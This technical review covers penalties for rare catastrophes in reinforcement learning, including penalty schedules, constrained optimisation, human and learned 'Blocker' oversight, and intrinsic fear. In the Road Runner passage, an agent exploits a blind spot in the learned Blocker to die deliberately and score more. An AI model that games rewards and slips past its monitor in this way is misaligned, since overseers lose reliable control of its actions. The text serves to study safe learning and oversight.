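An agent that keeps exploring can still take a long time to learn what a rare catastrophe costs. If an action fails with probability q and each failure costs P, then for a single try

average cost = qP

standard deviation = P × √(q(1 − q))

With a penalty of P = 1000 and a 0.1% chance of failure, the average penalty per try is 1 and the standard deviation is about 32. The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the agent needs about 1,000 tries to bring it down to 1, which is still as large as the average penalty, and about 100,000 tries to bring it down to 0.1. After 1,000 tries, there is a 37% chance that the agent has seen no failures and estimates the average penalty as zero.

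Raising the penalty P to make up for a lower risk of failure makes the average penalty harder to estimate. A penalty of one million for a one-in-a-million failure still averages 1 per try, but estimating that average with a standard error of 1 now takes about a million tries.

Q-learning with a fixed learning rate handles such penalties badly. It gives recent outcomes the most weight, so the agent alternates between ignoring the risk and avoiding the risky action. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1. Until the first failure, which comes after 1,000 tries on average, the estimate of the action's value does not reflect the risk. The failure then lowers the estimate by about 100, a hundred times the true average penalty per try. It takes 44 tries without a failure to bring the estimate back to within 1 of its old value. But an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 and four moves picks a move it considers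 bad only once in 40 visits to the state, so those 44 tries take about 1,760 visits.

Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined this problem in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, for agents that learn the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. Such an agent can judge an action by its bad outcomes, such as the return that only 1% of episodes fall below. Their example is a car that gains reward by speeding and very occasionally skids. They simulated returns over 50 steps with a failure chance of 5%, 1% or 0.5% at each step. At 5%, about 92% of episodes contain a failure. At 0.5%, only about 22% do, and the simulated returns cluster around the value for an episode without a failure.

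Judging actions by their worst outcomes makes the shortage of data more serious. For a given percentile, the variance of the usual estimate is inversely proportional to the square of the density of outcomes around it, so halving the density quadruples the variance. Somavaji NS and colleagues fit a standard curve for extreme values to the tail of the distribution, which lowers this variance and lets the agent extrapolate to losses it has not seen. The curve still has to be fitted to experience, so the agent needs fewer failures but still needs some.

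### Large penalties in a neural network

A failure changes one entry in a table of values, but it changes a neural network's estimates for many states at once. Networks commonly learn values by reducing the squared difference between an estimate and its target, so each sample affects the update in proportion to its error. Suppose a batch of 64 samples has one failure with an error of 1000 and 63 ordinary samples with an error of 1 each. The failure affects the update about 16 times as much as the other samples combined, even if those all change the network in the same direction, so the network learns almost nothing else about the task from that update.

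Engineers can limit such errors in several ways, each of which changes what the network learns. Gradient clipping shrinks an update that is too large, but the failure still sets its direction, and the ordinary samples in the batch count for even less than usual. Dividing all rewards by their standard deviation keeps the numbers small, but in the example with a standard deviation of 32, it reduces an ordinary reward of 1 to about 0.03.

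The Huber loss, another common choice, limits the gradient from any single sample. If the limit applies to errors above 1, a penalty of 1000 produces no larger a gradient than a penalty of 1. With a 0.1% chance of failure, the network then learns an average penalty of about 0.001 instead of 1, so the designer has unintentionally reduced the effective P from 1000 to 1.

Clipping the rewards themselves distorts the trade-off more visibly. Atari agents of the 2010s commonly limited every reward to between −1 and 1, so that the same training settings would work for games with very different scores. In the robot example that opened this section, clipping reduces the gop rewards of 10 and 12 and the penalty of 30 all to 1. The trained robot then prefers the safe route, worth 1, to the shortcut, worth 0.9, but only because clipping has erased the shortcut's higher reward. The untrained robot would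 now gain from trying only if the penalty were below 0.02, and it is 1.

Reward clipping can suit a task badly, as it does in the Atari game Pitfall. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes the game as having only 32 positive rewards, spread over 255 rooms, and small losses for many actions. The maximum score is 112,000 points, so a positive reward averages 3,500 points. Clipping reduces that reward to 1 but leaves the loss of a single point at −1. An agent that loses points twice on its way to a treasure therefore has a negative total for the trip.

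Algorithms without an exploration bonus scored 0 or less on Pitfall, where they learned to stand still or move back and forth near the start. Even algorithms with a bonus had not scored above 0 in tests with randomness and no human demonstrations, so a bonus does not always restore exploration as it did in MysteryPath. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute these failures to scarce positive rewards and frequent negative ones, but the earlier published results they summarise do not separate the effect of the negative rewards from the effects of scarce positive rewards or reward clipping.

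Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. It favours places it has rarely visited, so it keeps exploring even when it loses points on the way. When given the character's position and room, it averaged almost 60,000 points in the Atari game Pitfall. It explored in a simulator that it could reset, so failures during exploration wasted only computing time.

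Ecoffet and colleagues also imagine a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors and is told to minimise damage to itself. The instruction may teach it not to search, because at first it is much more likely to damage itself than to find anyone.

### What happens as the penalty grows

Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the lava penalty from 0 to 5 and found that low penalties led to unsafe policies and high penalties slowed learning. They used Q-learning with ε and the learning rate both set to 0.1, ran 10,000 episodes and averaged over 70 runs. Episodes under the unsafe policies were short because the lava ended them early.

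This is a controlled comparison, but the results are on a normalised scale, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size. Because the agent acted at random one time in ten throughout, the penalty could not stop exploration altogether, as it had in MysteryPath, but it did slow learning. Part of the delay probably comes from chance. The agent started next to the lava and its moves often went astray, so it kept falling in by accident, and each fall shifted an estimate by an amount proportional to P.

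Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) compared a low and a high penalty on two harder tasks in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. In the first, a simulated vehicle follows a winding reference line that swings 2.5 metres to each side, but the lane allows only 1.8 metres. In the second, a drone follows a vertical loop whose top is half a metre above a ceiling it must not cross. Each step outside the limits incurred a penalty of either 1 or 1000. They did ten training runs for each combination and tested each resulting policy on 1,000 episodes. They measured error as the root mean square distance from the reference, sideways for the vehicle and in all directions for the drone.

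| Task | Penalty per unsafe step | Safe episodes | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in lane | 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| Vehicle in lane | 1000 | 100% | 1.11 m |
| Drone under ceiling | 1 | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Drone under ceiling | 1000 | 99.9% | 1.14 m |

Even in theory, the low penalty was too small to give the agent much reason to keep the vehicle in the lane. Where the reference is furthest outside the lane, the agent loses about 7.6 per step in tracking reward by keeping to the edge, but the penalty for crossing it is only 1.

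The high penalty made the vehicle safe but doubled its tracking error. Part of that error was unavoidable because the reference leaves the lane. Even a driver who followed the reference wherever the lane allowed, and otherwise kept to the edge, would have an error of about 0.35 metres. The remaining 0.76 metres came from how the agent learned. The algorithm keeps its actions random during training, so an agent close to the edge will sometimes cross it and lose 1000, which teaches it to stay well inside. This was more caution than safety required, since Yun and colleagues' method, which corrects unsafe actions before they take effect, was safe in every episode with an error of 0.53 metres.

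The high penalty appears to have done much less harm for the drone, and the two tracking errors have overlapping confidence intervals. But unlike the vehicle agents, both drone agents began with a policy that could already fly the loop, which Yun and colleagues provided to avoid poor initial exploration. An agent that starts with a competent policy has already passed the stage at which a penalty harms exploration most.

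Both comparisons are controlled, but they test only two penalty sizes, a factor of 1,000 apart. For the vehicle, a penalty of 20 or 50 would have exceeded the gain from leaving the lane, with far less effect on the network's updates than a penalty of 1000. The results therefore show that 1 was too small and 1000 was harmful, but not how well a carefully chosen constant penalty would have done.

### Robots that stop and robots that crash

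Designers of physical robots have met the same problem, though their evidence is often a remark about training rather than an experiment. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 90-centimetre humanoid robot to cross stepping stones and narrow beams and to climb over boxes. They report that on the hardest terrain, a robot without prior training usually stops short of an obstacle instead of risking a fall. They call this "timidity" and say the robot never overcame it with the basic reward for following a commanded speed.

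The reward weights may explain this. A robot that stands upright and faces the right way, but ignores a command to walk straight ahead, still collects at least 3.1 of the 5.1 points available per step. If it steps onto the beam and falls, it can lose the reward from the rest of the episode. A robot that falls nearly every time is therefore better off stopping, which loses at most 2 points per step.

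Chen and colleagues added a bonus of 1.5 points whenever the robot's forward speed is between 30% and 150% of the command. The wide band lets the robot slow down to place its feet without losing the bonus, and a robot that stands still now gives up more reward. They also relaxed the rules for ending an episode during training. A robot that tips over has only a 1% chance per step of ending the episode, which leaves it about 100 steps on average to recover. At any time, a random tenth of the simulated robots can also hit their torso without ending the episode. Their account of timidity explains a design choice but includes no measurement of how much each change helped.

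Ending episodes at a failure can also have the opposite effect. In the robot-arm study *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, the arm has to reach a goal behind two pillars it cannot sense. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the arm's collision rate rose to 100% during training without the study's additional reward term. This evidence is also a remark, made to explain why collisions did not end the episode in the main experiments.

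The arm's other rewards are a likely cause. At every step, the arm receives a penalty equal to its distance from the goal in metres plus 0.05. At 20 centimetres from the goal, this penalty is 0.25 per step, while the collision penalty in the main experiments was 0.2. If the preliminary runs used similar values, an arm that had not yet found a way round the pillars lost less by crashing at once than by continuing to search.

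In the study's controlled comparison of collision penalties, collisions did not end the episode. Raising the penalty from 0.2 to 10 per step cut the share of episodes with a collision from 6.5% to 1.0% at the pillar size used in training. It also cut the share in which the arm reached the goal at all, from about 99% to about 91%. The lowest penalty had 30 runs and the highest only ten, and results varied widely between runs.

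Even so, a penalty 50 times as large did not stop the arm from trying. The arm received rewards for any progress towards the goal, long before its first success. The agents in MysteryPath received no reward until they reached the end of the path, and a penalty of 1/128 was enough to stop them from trying.

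## Adjusting the penalty during training

In the previous section's example, an untrained robot would attempt its task only if P was below 0.2, while a trained one would avoid a risky shortcut only if P was above 28. A penalty that changes during training can satisfy both conditions. The simplest method is a schedule that the designer fixes in advance. Other methods calculate the penalty from the agent's value estimates, or raise and lower it until the agent stays within a limit on failures.

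### Raising the penalty on a schedule

A designer whose agent stands still first has to find out whether the penalty is to blame, since poor sensors or too small a network could have the same effect. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, diagnosed the problem by splitting up the value function. Their simulated two-legged robot walks over obstacles. Its reward is a sum of terms, which include a reward for forward progress and a penalty for falling. An agent normally learns one value for the whole sum. This one learns a separate value for each term and adds them:

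Q = w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + …

Here Qᵢ is the expected return from term i alone under the current policy, and wᵢ is that term's weight.

The separate values also show which term most affects the agent's choices. MacGlashan and colleagues calculate how much each weighted value changes when the action changes slightly, and call this the term's influence. A term can have a large value but no influence if the agent would receive that value whatever it did.

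Early in training, the fall penalty had much more influence than the reward for forward progress. Because of the penalty, the robot learned to stand still before it learned anything about walking, and both the predicted and actual returns from forward progress were close to zero.

MacGlashan and colleagues then raised the weight on the fall penalty gradually from 0.01 to 1. The weight is applied to Qᵢ after it is learned, so changing the weight does not make the learned estimates wrong, whereas changing P would if there were a single value function. Over ten runs, the schedule significantly increased forward progress during the first 200,000 training updates. The agent eventually learned to walk well without the schedule too, so the benefit was faster learning. The comparison did not measure falls, and a robot that tries to walk sooner may well fall more often at first.

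The designer still has to choose the starting weight, the final penalty and the speed of the rise. The published schedule is a poor guide to speed because its formula and constants would bring the weight to 0.96 within about 5,000 updates, whereas according to the accompanying description it approaches 1 after a million. Any such schedule also depends on the amount of training rather than the robot's skill, so the penalty may become large before the robot can walk.

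*AGILE* (Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues, 2026), a training workflow for humanoid robots, keeps the penalty and reduces the chance of falling instead. Simulated forces hold the robot upright at first and then fade. One version weakens them only while enough of the simulated robots are standing, so the schedule depends on the robots' skill. In a test with five runs per version, forces that faded over the first 2,000 training iterations helped the robot recover sooner from an early period of negative rewards, and its final reward was higher.

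### Calculating the penalty from value estimates

The Minmax penalty depends on an environment's diameter and controllability, which a designer rarely knows. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore approximate it by the gap between the agent's highest and lowest value estimates. Their algorithm can be added to any method that learns a value function:

1. Set four records to 0: the lowest and highest reward so far, and the lowest and highest value so far.
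2. Take an action and observe the reward and the next state.
3. Update the lowest and highest reward.
4. Update the lowest and highest value, using the reward records and the value estimate for the current state.
5. Set P to the highest value minus the lowest value.
6. If the next state is unsafe, replace the reward with −P.
7. Update the policy and the value function as usual, and return to step 2.

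In their lava grid, where each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal gives 1, P is 0.1 after the first move and rises to about 1 when the agent first reaches the goal. The penalty therefore starts small and grows as the agent achieves more, without a schedule. It can still grow too early. For the untrained robot in the earlier example, the first success would raise P to at least 10, and the robot would then do better by waiting.

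Step 5 also creates a feedback loop, because the lowest value already includes past penalties. Suppose the agent fails with probability p from some state and otherwise earns nothing. The state's value is −pP, so the rule sets

P = highest value + pP, which settles at P = highest value / (1 − p)

If p is 0.5, P settles at twice the highest value, and if p is 0.9, at ten times. Harder environments therefore produce larger penalties, which partly makes up for leaving out controllability. In the lava grid, the learned penalty grew as random moves became more common.

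However, if failure is certain from some state, the formula has no solution, and P grows again each time the estimate for that state adjusts to it. P also never falls, because the algorithm stores extremes, so one bad estimate can raise it permanently. MacGlashan and colleagues found such estimates in a lunar landing game, where the predicted return from the crash penalty was sometimes positive, which is impossible.

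The main test of the algorithm was PointGoal1-Hard, a modified Safety Gym task in which a simple robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. Touching a hazard ends the episode with a reward of −1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues added their rule to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much each update changes the policy. They compared it with plain TRPO and with two methods designed to keep a cost within a limit. TRPO-Lagrangian adjusts a penalty weight, while constrained policy optimisation (CPO) builds the limit into each policy update. They ran each method ten times and set the cost limit to 0.

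TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO reached similar returns, but with relatively high failure rates and short episodes, because the robot took direct routes that often ended in a hazard. With the learned penalty, the robot failed far less often but got a lower return. Nangue Tasse and colleagues attribute the lower return to the reward for moving towards the goal, which a robot collects more slowly when it makes detours. The comparison shows that a penalty of 1 was too small for plain TRPO, but they did not test a larger constant, so it is unclear whether the learned penalty was better than one.

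The method is also limited to failures that end the episode. In the original PointGoal1 task, the robot can drive through a hazard and carry on, and the algorithm penalized it by P for every step inside. The algorithm still had fewer violations than the other methods, but it struggled to earn reward. The feedback loop is a likely cause, because a robot penalized several times in a row has a value below −P, which raises P further.

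The designer no longer chooses the size of the penalty but still has to identify the unsafe states, which all receive the same penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby, and suggest weighting the penalty by severity in future work.

### Making a fall worse than carrying on

Zhao and colleagues call an agent "suicidal" if it ends episodes early to escape negative rewards. The penalty needed to prevent this changes as the agent learns. Their remedy, the value-bootstrapped termination, adds the estimated value of continuing to the last reward and then subtracts a fixed amount σ:

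last reward = ordinary reward + γ × V(last state) − σ

Reaching a goal adds σ instead of subtracting it, and running out of time does neither.

In the earlier task, with a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, surviving is worth −100. With σ = 5, a fall now returns −1 − 99 − 5 = −105. If the reward is +1 per step instead, surviving is worth 100 and a fall returns 1 + 99 − 5 = 95. In both cases a fall is 5 worse than continuing, so the same σ works for both tasks.

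If a state always leads to a fall, the margin grows beyond 5. The formula calculates the state's new target from its own estimate, so every update lowers the estimate again, until it has dropped by σ / (1 − γ), or 500. This has the same effect as penalizing the robot by 5 at every step forever after the fall, as Thomas and colleagues did in their bound on the penalty.

Zhao and colleagues compared the rule with a hand-tuned penalty on a humanoid robot that had to stand up from the ground. Across five runs of each version, the rule led to fewer bad endings and much less variation between runs. They divide rewards by a running measure of the rewards' spread before applying σ, and a σ of 5 worked on all their tasks.

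The method relies on accurate value estimates, since an error in the last state's estimate goes directly into the training target. If the value network's errors grow after a designer adopts the rule, Zhao and colleagues recommend reducing σ or fixing the reward first. The designer also decides which endings count as bad. The agent will still accept a small chance of falling if the reward is high enough, because σ sets the penalty for a fall but doesn't limit the probability of one.

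### Setting a limit on failures

A designer who knows how much risk is acceptable can state it directly. A constrained problem asks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

expected cost ≤ d

If the cost is 1 for an episode with a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of catastrophe. The limit d is then the highest probability the designer will accept.

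The usual method keeps a penalty and adjusts it. The agent maximises return minus P times cost, and after each batch of episodes, training updates the penalty:

new P = max(0, P + step size × (measured cost − d))

The penalty P rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is within it, but never goes below zero. A penalty adjusted in this way is called a Lagrange multiplier.

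Suppose a safe policy returns 1 with no risk, a risky policy returns 10 with a 20% chance of catastrophe, and the risk limit is 10%. The best solution is to flip a fair coin at the start of each episode to choose between them, which gives a 10% risk and an average return of 5.5. As in the earlier example from Massiani and colleagues, no fixed penalty produces this mixture. With a penalty of P for catastrophe, the risky policy is worth 10 − 0.2P, so the agent prefers it when P is below 45 and prefers the safe policy when P is above 45.

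A multiplier can find the value 45 without the designer calculating it, but P tends to swing around that value instead of settling because the agent is indifferent there. Suppose each update uses 100 episodes, the step size is 10, and the agent needs 20 updates to change its policy after P crosses 45. The risky policy exceeds the limit by 0.1, which raises P by 1 per update, and the safe policy lowers P by 1 per update.

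The penalty P starts at zero and reaches 65 before the agent becomes safe. By then the agent has had about 1,300 catastrophes. P then falls, and the agent stays safe until P reaches 25. From then on, the agent alternates between 40 risky updates and 40 safe ones. Its average risk is the permitted 10%, but at any given moment its risk is either 20% or zero. If training stops during a risky stretch, the finished agent has twice the permitted risk.

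The delay is much longer when catastrophes are rare. If the risk and the limit are both 100 times smaller, at 0.2% and 0.1%, the risky policy exceeds the limit by only 0.1 percentage points. P then rises 100 times more slowly and must reach 4,500 instead of 45, so the same step size requires 10,000 times as many updates. A larger step size shortens the delay but makes P vary more with chance, since 82% of batches of 100 episodes would contain no catastrophe even at twice the permitted risk.

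### Responding to the current violation

The multiplier is slow because it adds up past violations. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a term that responds to the present one:

effective P = P + α × excess / (sensitivity² + a small constant)

The excess is how far the cost is over the limit, or zero if the cost is within it. The sensitivity measures how strongly the cost responds to small changes in the policy's parameters. The extra term comes from the smallest change in the parameters that would remove a fraction α of the excess. If the cost is very sensitive, a small change is enough and a larger one would overshoot. With an excess of 10 and α = 0.3, the change has length 0.6 if the sensitivity is 5, and 0.06 if it is 50.

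The extra term is zero when the agent stays within the limit, so it doesn't change the solutions of the constrained problem. In the example with two policies, the multiplier would still have to reach 45, but the penalty would be stronger as soon as the agent exceeded the limit.

Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine simulated driving and movement tasks, with five runs per task and a cost limit of 25. The table compares CSPO with PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with an ordinary multiplier and is the same as CSPO with α set to zero.

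| Task | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian cost | CSPO return | CSPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.8 | 22.0 | 23.8 | 23.7 |
| CarGoal | 27.7 | 26.8 | 27.1 | 24.0 |
| Ant | 3,134 | 24.3 | 3,232 | 24.5 |
| Hopper | 607 | 22.6 | 1,692 | 7.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 | 24.6 | 2,008 | 15.5 |

CSPO's average cost was within the limit on all nine tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian's exceeded it on four. CSPO's gains in return were mostly small, and the confidence intervals overlap on PointGoal and Ant. On HalfCheetah, another method, FOCOPS, achieved a return of 2,871 within the limit.

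An older remedy adjusts the multiplier according to the current violation and its rate of change, as well as the accumulated total. In the same tests, it did well on HalfCheetah, with a return of 2,798, but reached only 6.4 on PointGoal, so responding quickly to violations does not guarantee a good result.

CSPO also takes time to correct a violation. On a humanoid running task, it needed an average of 2.3 training epochs of 20,000 steps each to get back within the limit when the cost was least sensitive to the policy, and 6.2 epochs, or more than 120,000 steps, when it was most sensitive. The limit of 25 in these tasks allows repeated minor violations in every episode, such as driving through a hazard, so the results are weak evidence about failures that must almost never happen. Belouadah and colleagues add that their sensitivity estimates may become noisy when costs are sparse, as they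 are for rare catastrophes.

The designer still chooses the cost signal, the limit and α. Belouadah and colleagues used α = 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion, where they expected sudden, large violations. They also proposed setting α automatically to the excess divided by the limit, up to a maximum of 1.

### Fixed penalties on the excess

A designer can avoid the swings by giving up the multiplier and using a fixed function of the excess. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start the pressure before the agent reaches the limit. Let x be the cost minus the limit, so that x is negative when the agent is within it. Their method, IP3O, subtracts η times the following function from the objective:

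x if x ≥ 0, and α × (exp(x/α) − 1) if x < 0

Above the limit, each extra unit of cost adds η to the penalty. Below it, each extra unit adds only η × exp(x/α), where x is the cost minus the limit. The penalty is negative there, so staying below the limit earns a small reward, which levels off at ηα. Without this levelling off, an agent could keep increasing its reward by being needlessly cautious.

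In the example with two policies, this shape makes a mixture optimal. With η = 50 and α = 0.1, the best mixture has a risk of 8.9%, which is safer than the limit requires, and a return of about 5.0, which is below the true optimum of 5.5. Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that their problem and the constrained one have the same solution whenever η is at least the correct multiplier, which is 45 here. The example contradicts this theorem at η = 50. They acknowledge in an appendix that the incentive continues to act within the limit and restricts the return. If η is below 45, the agent takes the risky policy every time.

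The designer chooses η, α and the cost limit. Hazra and colleagues set η to 20, the limit to 25, and α to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0 depending on the benchmark. IP3O had the lowest overall violations on two of three sets of benchmark tasks and came close to the best on the third. The choice of α matters considerably. On two running tasks, an α of 0.1 brought higher rewards but frequent violations, and values above 0.5 hardly improved safety.

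Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, square the excess instead:

penalty = β × excess²

The penalty per extra unit of cost is then 2β × excess, which is zero at the limit and grows with the violation. In the same example, β = 2,250 gives a mixture with 11% risk, slightly over the limit, and β = 22,500 reduces the risk to 10.1%. If breaking the limit increases reward, a squared penalty always leaves a small violation, and reducing it requires a larger β.

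Wolf and colleagues study agents that have no task reward and only explore, spreading their visits as evenly as possible over states and actions within a safety limit. They object to guarantees that cover only the average over training, because safe and unsafe periods can cancel out. They prove that their method's final policy comes close to achieving the best objective and meeting the limit, provided β grows in inverse proportion to the permitted error. Halving that error multiplies the proven bound on the number of training episodes by about 64, though they expect far fewer episodes to be enough in practice.

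They compared the method with one that uses a multiplier, using saved policies from the end of training. In a grid world, 97.2% of their policies exceeded the limit by no more than 0.1, against 65.3% for the multiplier. In a task where a cart has to swing up a pole without leaving a short stretch of track, the figures were 96.9% and 70.0%. The cart also kept the pole up for more than 60 steps in 86.1% of checks, against 41.6% with the multiplier, so it had not become safe by standing still.

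Setting β too high mainly slowed training. In the grid world, increasing it from 0.005 to 100 raised the training needed from about 2,200 epochs to 10,000 but hardly changed how widely the final policy explored. Exploration was the objective here, so the agent always had a reason to leave familiar states. An agent with a sparse task reward has no such reason unless the designer adds an exploration bonus, and a large β could still stop it from exploring.

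## Preventing catastrophes while the agent is still learning

Raising P cannot prevent the first catastrophe because a penalty changes the agent's estimates only after a failure. An agent that faces several unrelated dangers has to fail at least once to learn about each one. In the lava grid, an agent with a table of values learns separately that stepping right from the start and stepping down from the ledge both end in lava. A neural network can generalise from one danger to another, but only if it represents the two similarly. Raising P may reduce repeat failures, but to avoid failing at all, the agent needs information that doesn't come from its own failures, such as a person's judgement or a model of the environment.

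### A human who blocks dangerous actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, put a human overseer between the agent and its environment. At each step the agent proposes an action. If the overseer considers it catastrophic, they replace it with a safe one and give the agent the penalty P for proposing it, without the catastrophe happening. A neural network called the Blocker then learns to imitate the overseer's decisions. It takes over from the human and stays in place permanently.

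The researchers tested this on three Atari games and defined one outcome in each as a catastrophe. A human oversaw a slowed-down game for 4.5 hours, and the Blocker then oversaw 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

| Game | Catastrophe | No oversight | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Over 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | Over 10,000 | 0 |
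| Road Runner | Losing a life on level 1 | Over 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

A comparison agent also started under human oversight, but afterwards its catastrophes were penalized rather than blocked. The penalty exceeded the best return any agent had achieved by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 points in Road Runner, so no later reward could make up for a catastrophe. The agent had far fewer catastrophes than one without oversight, but its catastrophe rate did not appear to approach zero in any of the games. The researchers published no exact totals for this agent, but the charts in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018), a short version of the study, extend to 80 catastrophes for Pong and 180,000 for Space Invaders.

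The Space Invaders agent could not receive a dominant penalty because its algorithm clipped every reward to 1 or −1. The penalty for shooting a barrier was therefore the same size as the reward for hitting one invader. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, an agent that hits an invader every 20 moves expects a return of about 4.5, several times the largest penalty. The agent gains overall from shooting through the barrier if the shot leads to two extra hits soon afterwards.

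In Road Runner the penalty was large enough, but at random times the agent got stuck with a policy that made it die quickly. This is probably because when almost every attempt ends in death, every action has an estimated value close to −P, and the agent has little evidence that any of them is better. Agents with a Blocker improved faster than penalty-only agents and reached much higher scores.

Road Runner also exposed a weakness of the Blocker. An agent can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of level 1 than by playing level 2. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker did not recognise the danger, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000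 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average rate from 2,000 to 100 deaths per million frames.

### The cost of human attention

The overseer's time depends on how often the agent attempts a catastrophe:

human time = time per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × attempts needed

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation and the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, so collecting the 120 examples the Blocker needed took about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days.

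Penalties make this problem worse by teaching the agent to avoid the places where the overseer needs to see it. In Space Invaders, the agent responded to blocking by staying to the left of the leftmost barrier, so the overseer saw no attempts to shoot the other two barriers. To avoid an estimated 70 hours of labelling, the researchers started some episodes in the centre or on the right.

The Blocker did save time. In the 2018 version, Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing all 5 million frames of Space Invaders would have taken 125 hours, whereas they spent 4 hours labelling 40,000 frames. At that rate 5 million frames would take 500 hours, so the 125-hour estimate is right only if the human labels one frame in four, which is how often the agent chooses an action. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game whose ledges are spread over many rooms, the 2017 estimate was at least a year.

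### Why agents return to known dangers

Blocking also let the researchers test why the penalty-only agent never stopped failing. They counted how often a trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe while the Blocker was active, varying whether the agent kept learning and whether its choices included randomness. The table shows attempts per episode.

| Policy | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
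|---|---|---|
| Random choice of action | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

An agent that always took its most probable action still attempted a catastrophe about once in 13 episodes while it was learning, so random exploration was not the main cause of such attempts. During training, the probability the agent gave to a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and three in ten.

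A neural network can lose something it has learned when its training data no longer include it, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An agent that avoids a danger produces no new examples of it. Many agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of recent moves, and if the buffer holds a million moves, a million safe moves will push out every failure. Keeping all past moves only delays the problem. If an agent fails 100 times early on and then plays safely, failures make up 0.001% of its data after 10 million moves, and a random batch of 32 moves includes one about once in 3,000 batches. Meanwhile, every update to other estimates can shift the estimate for the dangerous action. Raising the penalty P makes each stored failure count for more, but doesn't make failures appear in the data more often.

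A table of values does not have this problem, because changing one entry leaves the others alone.

### Intrinsic fear

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, which first appeared in 2016, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) train a separate network, the classifier F, to estimate the probability F(s) that state s will lead to a catastrophe within k moves. After each catastrophe, the algorithm stores the last k states before it in a danger buffer, which it never empties. Earlier states from the same episode go into a safe buffer, as do states from episodes without a catastrophe. After every move, the algorithm trains F on equal numbers of states from the two buffers.

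The agent itself is a deep Q-network, or DQN, which uses a neural network in place of Q-learning's table. The algorithm subtracts a penalty from the target towards which each update moves an estimate:

new target = reward + γ × best Q in the next state − P × F(next state)

The agent keeps receiving a penalty near the danger, even after a million moves without a failure. But the classifier needs real catastrophes to learn from, so the method can help prevent repeated failures but not the first one.

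A penalty on states near a danger could also drive the agent away from places the best policy would use. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this loss for rewards between 0 and 1 and an accurate classifier. If the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, then

loss in average reward per step ≤ P × ε

With P = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.005 of reward per step. With P = 40, the value used in one experiment, the bound becomes useless once ε reaches 0.025, because the permitted loss is then 1, the whole range of the reward. The bound is least informative when reward rises up to the edge of a danger, because the best policy then spends more time near that edge. A second theorem covers classifier errors, whose effect is proportional to P and shrinks as the classifier gets more data. Neither theorem limits the number of catastrophes.

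In the experiment with P = 40, a player on a hill earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. An ordinary DQN soon learned to avoid the edge, but later came to always walk uphill. With intrinsic fear and k = 5, every agent stopped falling within 14 episodes.

In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, k = 5 worked in some runs and failed in others, because by five moves before a fall the agent could no longer recover. Lipton and colleagues raised k to 20. They also found that sampling catastrophes more often from the replay buffer, without a classifier, did no better than the ordinary DQN.

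Lipton and colleagues then treated each lost life as a catastrophe in three Atari games, with P = 0.5 and k = 5. In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher and lost fewer lives than the ordinary DQN. In Seaquest, it scored higher but lost lives about as often, and they suspect the extra points had made dying worthwhile. In Freeway, the ordinary DQN scored no points in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved quickly.

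The Freeway result is the opposite of the one in MysteryPath, where a small penalty stopped all progress. Lipton and colleagues credit the extra feedback from the classifier, but do not explain why the chicken did not learn to stay off the road. They raised P gradually from zero in all their experiments, which may have helped.

### Failing in a learned model

An agent that can predict the results of its actions can fail in simulation first. Thomas and colleagues train a set of neural networks on real experience to predict the next state and reward. The networks simulate ten moves under the agent's current policy, starting from states it has actually visited. The designer supplies a test for unsafe states, and the agent receives the full penalty for any simulated state that is unsafe. Simulated moves make up 90% of the data for each policy update.

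The researchers compared this method with four model-free safe-learning methods on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a cheetah that must not land on its head, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. Over five runs per method, their method achieved similar or better returns with a fraction of the violations. The same algorithm without a penalty learned about as quickly but had more violations, so the model alone was not enough to keep violations low.

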